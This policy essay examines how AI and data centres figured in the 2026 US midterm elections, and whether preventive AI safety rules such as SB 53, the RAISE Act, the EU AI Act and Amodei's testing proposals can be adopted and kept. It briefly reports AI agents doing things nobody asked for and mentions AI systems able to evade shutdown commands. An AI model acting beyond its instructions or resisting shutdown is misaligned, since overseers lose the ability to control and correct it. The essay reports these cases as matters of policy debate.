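| Whether AI and data centres were a factor in their vote for Congress | NBC News exit poll | 56% said crucial or major |
| The most important issue facing the country | NBC News poll, October | 3% said AI data centres |
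| What drove their vote | Cygnal, after the election | 1% said AI |
| The most important issue facing the country | AP Voter Poll | About 40% said the economy, about 30% the state of democracy |

The AP Voter Poll reached about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The poll's results on top issues come from a second PBS News report. AI did not come close to the economy or democracy in any survey that made people choose one issue.

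The exit poll's 56 per cent is compatible with the much lower figures, because voters asked about one subject at a time can call several of them major, including subjects that did not change their vote. The exit poll also combined AI and data centres, so it cannot separate fear of the technology from annoyance about data centres. Some of the concern about data centres was probably also counted in the answers about the economy. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes this argument, noting that voters' main worry about data centres was the price of electricity and that the cost of living ranked first in the October poll.

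How people voted when the issue conflicted with their party is a better sign of how much it mattered to them. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. They could reject a data centre on a ballot measure without voting against their party, but not in a race for Congress.

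Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters in an exit poll by Hart Research for the advocacy group Climate Power, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The poll measured which party voters preferred on the issue, not how many votes the issue decided.

### A safety mandate, a local revolt or a swing against the government

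Politicians and commentators soon offered competing explanations. Casar, who had proposed the ban on superintelligence with Sanders, called the revolt against data centres the "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Some candidates with strong positions on AI won. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, had called for a ban on superintelligence and a federal agency to regulate AI. Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored an early state AI law in Colorado, took a House seat from a Republican.

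But El-Sayed tied AI to jobs and the cost of living, so we can't tell how many of his supporters wanted the ban. Voting for a Democrat was also a poor way to show support for AI safety. When Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI, the two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres.

Local burdens explain the ballot measures much better. The measures were about buildings, and the complaints were mostly about how the buildings affect the places around them. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions, which a national swing towards the Democrats cannot explain.

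Voters' exhaustion with Trump can account for much of what happened to the candidates. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that most voters in the AP Voter Poll seemed exhausted by him. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026), but Republicans lost nearly every close race that year. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "AI boosters". We can't say whether that record lost anyone a seat without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too.

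Advertising data offer a little evidence against data centres having had a large effect on candidates' results. Reason reports an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason attributes this to Republicans having also turned against data centres, which left Democrats less to attack. For example, six weeks before he lost, Texas governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data centre permits. Campaigns may also have used the message most in races they expected to be difficult, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

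Researchers could get better evidence by comparing precincts near proposed data centres with similar precincts elsewhere, as others have done for wind turbines. If the local burdens of data centres moved votes for Congress, the swing against politicians who backed the projects should be larger near the sites. If voters were turning against the government in general, the swing should be about the same in both places. Neither result would show much about whether AI safety won votes. To test that, researchers would need to compare candidates of the same party who took different positions on testing AI models, allowing for how strongly each district leans towards the party. If safety won votes, candidates who campaigned for testing should have done better than their party usually does in their districts.

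Pollsters could separate the motives by asking people who voted for a ban whether they would still want it if the company paid for its own power and water, or if the data centre did no AI work. The AI Policy Institute's question about data centres could not do this, because its safeguards mixed AI safety with job protections. The clearest test would be a ballot measure that required safety testing at a stated cost to taxpayers, but the 2026 data centre contests did not include one.

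### Visible costs and future catastrophes

The elections show that an issue connected with AI can gain salience quickly. In March 2025, Change Research found that 65 per cent of voters favoured building data centres across the country and 14 per cent opposed it. Thirteen months later, 36 per cent were in favour and 53 per cent opposed. Companies had proposed data centres in specific towns, where residents could attend meetings, sign petitions and vote. A dangerous AI model is not tied to one place, so a town cannot keep it out by changing its zoning rules.

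The measures also reversed the timing of a policy investment, because their benefits came first. A town that bans a data centre immediately avoids noise, construction and pressure on its water supply, while most of the jobs, property tax revenue and other benefits it gives up would have come later. Patient voters may have good reasons to make that choice, but impatient ones would make it too. The votes show that many Americans will turn down an AI company's money, but they are not evidence that Americans will make sacrifices now to prevent a future catastrophe.

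Restrictions adopted for local reasons could still slow AI. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. How long the slowdown lasted would depend on the local complaints. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, campaigned for a moratorium on data centres until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Those laws could end the moratorium without any testing of AI models.

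## Whether the lessons from other policies carry over to AI risk

The data centre measures dealt with buildings, and rules on AI models themselves have hardly any track record because the first American law aimed at catastrophic AI risk has been in force for less than a year. Forecasts about such rules therefore depend on which older policy areas AI resembles. The table compares AI with four fields on six points that could affect whether a government adopts a preventive policy and keeps it.

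| | AI | Climate | Pensions | Pandemics | Arms control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | Disputed: a few years, decades or never | Under way, worst effects over decades | Decades, on a date actuaries can estimate | Any year | Any day |
| Visibility of success | Low, though close calls are visible | Emissions are countable, avoided warming is not | High: the fund pays out | Low between outbreaks | High for weapons cut, low for wars avoided |
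| Who pays first | A few companies and their investors | Households and heavy industry | Workers and employers | Taxpayers | Armed forces and weapons makers |
| Organised opposition | Rich but divided | Strong | Moderate | Weak, but defenders are weak too | Strong, often inside government |
| Rivalry between states | Strong | Moderate | None | Moderate | Strong |
| Expert agreement | Low | High | High | High that another will come, low on when | Mixed |

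None of the policies compared here closely matches AI policy. AI resembles arms control in the rivalry involved and pandemics in how visible the risk is. The companies that would pay first for regulation are few, as were the chemical firms that made CFCs.

The timing of AI risk is harder to predict than that of problems in most other policy areas. Actuaries can calculate the year in which a pension fund will run out of money. By contrast, BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports Amodei's view that models cannot yet build their successors without human help but could do so "in the near future". Politicians who would rather wait can find respected experts who think there is time.

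Successful prevention is hard for people to see, but close calls may partly make up for that. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had done things nobody asked for. Climate and pension campaigners rarely had such incidents to point to. But people can take a close call either as a warning or as proof that the existing safeguards work.

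The opposition is rich but divided, and companies that agree about the danger can still disagree about who should have the power to stop them. A few hours after Amodei published his November essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called in an essay for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that their essay didn't specify a government role, a waiting period or a means of enforcement. Brockman is also a large donor to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation.

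### Whether AI risk is a long-term problem at all

People who expect governments to neglect AI risk can argue that the nearness of a danger has never been enough to stop governments from neglecting it. COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans when Congress passed its 2022 spending law with no money for pandemic preparedness. Like pandemic preparedness, a preventive AI law imposes certain, immediate burdens, and its benefit is a harm that doesn't happen. On this view, the danger could also return with each new generation of models, so the rules would have to hold for as long as anyone can build dangerous systems, through decades of recessions, changes of government and quiet periods.

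Events in 2026 give this argument some support. On 29 September, after months of incidents, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up what the companies agreed to do as "police yourselves".

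However, a testing rule for the most advanced AI models might meet less resistance than other long-term policies, because its costs would fall first on about five companies and would not appear on voters' fuel receipts or payslips. Most voters would also live to see the benefits, and in the survey experiments a delay of under ten years reduced support for a policy by only a few points. Parts of the industry are also asking for rules. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. DuPont, by comparison, turned against CFCs only when it expected to sell the substitutes.

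Companies are already accepting some costs voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. If the public wants rules, and some of the few companies that would pay most of the costs accept them, Congress should find it easier to vote for AI safety than for a carbon tax. If Congress still fails to act, the causes would be lobbying, a veto or fear of China, which more patient voters would not remove.

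This second argument is weaker on costs than it first appears, because costs that start with a few companies can spread. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Anthropic listed on the stock market less than two weeks before the essay appeared. As pension funds and small investors buy shares in AI companies, more voters will have savings that a slowdown could reduce. Users would also notice if a rule held back a product they rely on at work.

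In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject a premise shared by both sides, that the speed of AI progress determines how much time society has. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe. The position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

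Kapoor and colleagues think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform to keep doing their job. They want a broad set of defences that includes making AI systems behave as intended but centres on society's resilience, currently the most neglected part. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so rules that bind a few developers could not be enough. They criticise both people who would protect every existing arrangement from disruption and the many opponents of the industry who treat slower progress as the main way to stay safe.

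Their disagreement with Amodei is largely about whether AI can soon automate AI research. In their first tests, AI agents did open-ended research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. In their view, the gap is widening between AI's performance on such work and on tasks where a computer can check the answer. They plan to repeat the tests with better models. According to Constantin, Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Both can be true, because a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. If later agents pass the open-ended tests, the case for a slow transition will be much weaker.

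Resilience is politically harder than Kapoor and colleagues' essay suggests. Better hospital capacity, software security and disease surveillance cost taxpayers money every year, much like the preparedness spending that won presidents no votes in American counties. Rules for a handful of companies would cost taxpayers far less. But resilience also helps against ordinary cyberattacks and outbreaks, so lawmakers can support it without agreeing that AI might cause extinction. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of AI, its risks are closer to the standard long-term problem than Amodei thinks, and the measures they favour are the ones democracies have most often neglected.

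Evidence from other fields suggests that voters' impatience is a minor obstacle to rules on leading AI developers. The rivalry with China is a bigger obstacle, and so is the fact that people don't see the harm a successful rule prevents. Both would remain even if the danger were only a few years away.

### What has happened to AI laws so far

The first significant American measure, and the easiest to reverse, was an executive order that President Joe Biden issued in October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Statutes have lasted better, but politicians weakened or delayed each of the main ones.

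| Law | What it requires | What politicians weakened or delayed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers publish plans for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024; legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 in 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | Governor Kathy Hochul had the top fine cut from $30 million to $3 million and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models removed | Takes effect in January 2027 |
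| European Union, AI Act | Duties that rise with the risk, including safety duties for the most powerful models | The Commission proposed postponing duties on "high-risk" uses, and the Parliament and governments agreed | Duties on powerful models in force; high-risk uses due from December 2027 |

All of this weakening happened before the relevant duties took effect. Patashnik warns that the fight over a reform continues after it passes. That applies here, but opponents of AI rules have so far won most of their concessions earlier, from governors and from the Commission. The provisions they removed include two from the vetoed Californian bill, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm.

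The requirements that remained were easy to meet. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that California and New York law already requires developers to publish safety frameworks and "system cards", which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. The leading companies were publishing both before any law required it. The survival of these laws is therefore weak evidence about whether a rule that blocked a profitable product would survive. Quartz reported that Anthropic now wants "more serious and binding regulation".

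The duties that Europe postponed have little to do with catastrophe, so headlines about the delay can mislead. They cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, and AI inside products such as medical devices. Official technical standards were late, and the heads of dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause. The duties on the most powerful general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025. Developers of these models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

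One plausible reason for the difference is that the delayed rules would have burdened thousands of European firms, while the rules on powerful models fall mostly on a few American ones. If so, the firms' nationality matters as well as their number.

Congress could override the American state laws, a threat the European law does not face. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that had them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center,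 a campaign group, maintains that no president or agency can erase a state law and has contested every such move since.

In June 2026, a 269-page House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little against the dangers of advanced AI. By late October there was still no comprehensive federal law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

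The leading companies disagree about how far federal law should override state law. OpenAI proposed writing California's, New York's and Illinois's measures into federal law and then barring states from going further, which the Institute for Security and Technology reports under the name "reverse federalism". Anthropic wants any override to be "surgical" and to leave states free to legislate on matters such as child safety. In his November essay, Amodei went further and argued that federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas.

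These positions matter more for AI than they would for pensions. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June essay that accompanied Anthropic's proposals, that AI could hardly program four years earlier but wrote most of the leading AI companies' code by mid-2026. A three-year freeze would have covered most of a period that long, and a ceiling based on 2025 laws would have held states to rules written before the incidents of 2026.

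So the state laws have survived largely because their opponents could not get a majority for any replacement. Canada's pension reform is better protected, because the federal government needs the provinces' consent to undo it. American states have no such veto, so Congress and the president could void both SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a single law. The most likely way might be a weak federal law that its sponsors presented as a safety measure. The Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 make federal preemption less likely for now.

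### Proposals on the table

Amodei's outline is the most detailed of the late-2026 proposals. Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, instead of waiting for its release. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. According to Parekh, the government could then block a release or even a training run, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Embedded evaluators would work much as bank examiners do. To pace development, Amodei would stop models that reach set levels of capability without matching safeguards. He now prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

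Of the six points, this outline does well on who pays and on expert disagreement. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely can accept a rule that takes effect only if a test finds something alarming. The outline also gives the public visible results, since evaluators could report what they had caught. It is weaker on rivalry between countries and on support. It binds only countries that adopt it, though Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

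Some of the lukewarm reactions come from people who want much more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei on state laws and on keeping companies liable for harm they cause, but considers the standard Anthropic sets for itself "woefully inadequate". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85.

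That complaint concerns the 14 days that Anthropic will wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Häggström supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, while six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the law would add up to between 360 and 540 days. The effect also depends on how long a generation takes without any wait. The next table shows how much longer each generation would take if all progress stopped during the wait.

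| Time to build a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 12% longer | 50% longer | 75% longer |
| 60 days | 23% longer | 100% longer | 150% longer |
| 30 days | 47% longer | 200% longer | 300% longer |

These are upper limits, because researchers could continue working with older models during the wait. A fixed wait slows development more as development speeds up, which is the situation that worries its supporters, whereas most rules lose force as the technology advances. But companies' incentive to evade the wait or seek its repeal would also grow as development sped up.

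The *Pacing the Frontier* statement asks for far less. It requests US government support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow frontier AI deliberately, but it sets no limits itself. Its reasoning is that each company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and no one yet has a way to slow everyone together. The proposal addresses rivalry directly and would cost voters almost nothing. It fits Jacobs's strict definition of a policy investment better than most AI rules do, because it would build something for later use. Its weakness is that research money needs a new vote every year, which is also what undid pandemic preparedness. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

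The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose the largest and most visible burden. Besides the ban and the pause, Sanders and Casar propose a cabinet-level agency to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligent system. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, but the ban would apply to Americans before any rival country had agreed to one.

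Like the policies that survived in other fields, the bill's pause would continue if nobody acted, because it would last until the new agency had rules in place. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, a developer could go ahead if the federal testing centre missed its deadline. But the carbon prices ended even though they would have continued by default, and the breadth of the ban would help a campaign for repeal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would outlaw. Voters who support stopping a future danger may be less willing to lose tools they already use.

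### Which devices could transfer

An independent regulator has a clearer role in AI than in climate policy, because it could change testing requirements in weeks without waiting for a legislature. Keeping it independent and competent would be difficult. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities without a vote in Congress. An agency that a minister can redirect offers little more protection than an executive order. A fixed term for its head, funding from fees on developers, and duties written into statute would make changes slower and more public, though the fees would give the regulator a reason to please developers.

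Triggers agreed in advance suit AI particularly well because people who disagree about the odds can still agree on a response. Canada's pension law uses one to stop ministers from putting off a decision. The AI companies' own triggers have been weaker. Anthropic wrote its thresholds, judges whether it has met them and can revise the consequences. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy that contained them and dropped a promise to hold back more capable models if its safeguards fell short. It later announced that it had met the research threshold, and the 14-day wait that followed was a voluntary experiment. A legal trigger would need an outside body to take the measurement and a consequence that the company could not change.

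Compensation has drawn little attention in the AI debate, but one form is already on offer. Overriding state laws would greatly benefit companies that would otherwise face dozens of different rules, and both OpenAI's framework and the Obernolte and Trahan draft pair an override with new duties. Similar bargains won over the Joint Chiefs in 1963 and some Republican senators in 2010, in exchange for more underground tests and more weapons money. An override would also have a drawback, since it would sideline the states, which have acted fastest. Compensation with fewer drawbacks might be public money for testing and security, or a guarantee that regulators will decide by a fixed date.

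Verification is the hardest device to carry over to AI agreements between countries. Each side in the 1963 test ban could detect the other's explosions from a distance, but no instrument can show from abroad what a model inside a data centre can do. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the electricity that large training runs need, though this would help less if developers learned to do more with fewer chips. Within one country, embedded evaluators could see much more. The United States and China have got as far as an incident hotline, which needs no inspectors but places no limits on either country. Amodei welcomes the hotline in a footnote.

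Some of the methods that worked best for other policies would probably fail for AI risk. Long notice made the 1983 pension reform acceptable, and poorer countries accepted the ozone treaty partly because they had ten extra years to comply. Delays like these are no use against a danger that might arrive within five years. British governments set carbon budgets 12 years ahead, but nobody can sensibly set a limit on AI capabilities for 2038.

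Detailed definitions in statute also go out of date. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Commission could not fine the developers of such models until more than five years after that draft. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so it would not cover an equally dangerous model trained with less. The law requires a yearly review of its definitions, but the legislature must pass any change, so a definition that a new training method made obsolete in the spring could still be in force the following year.
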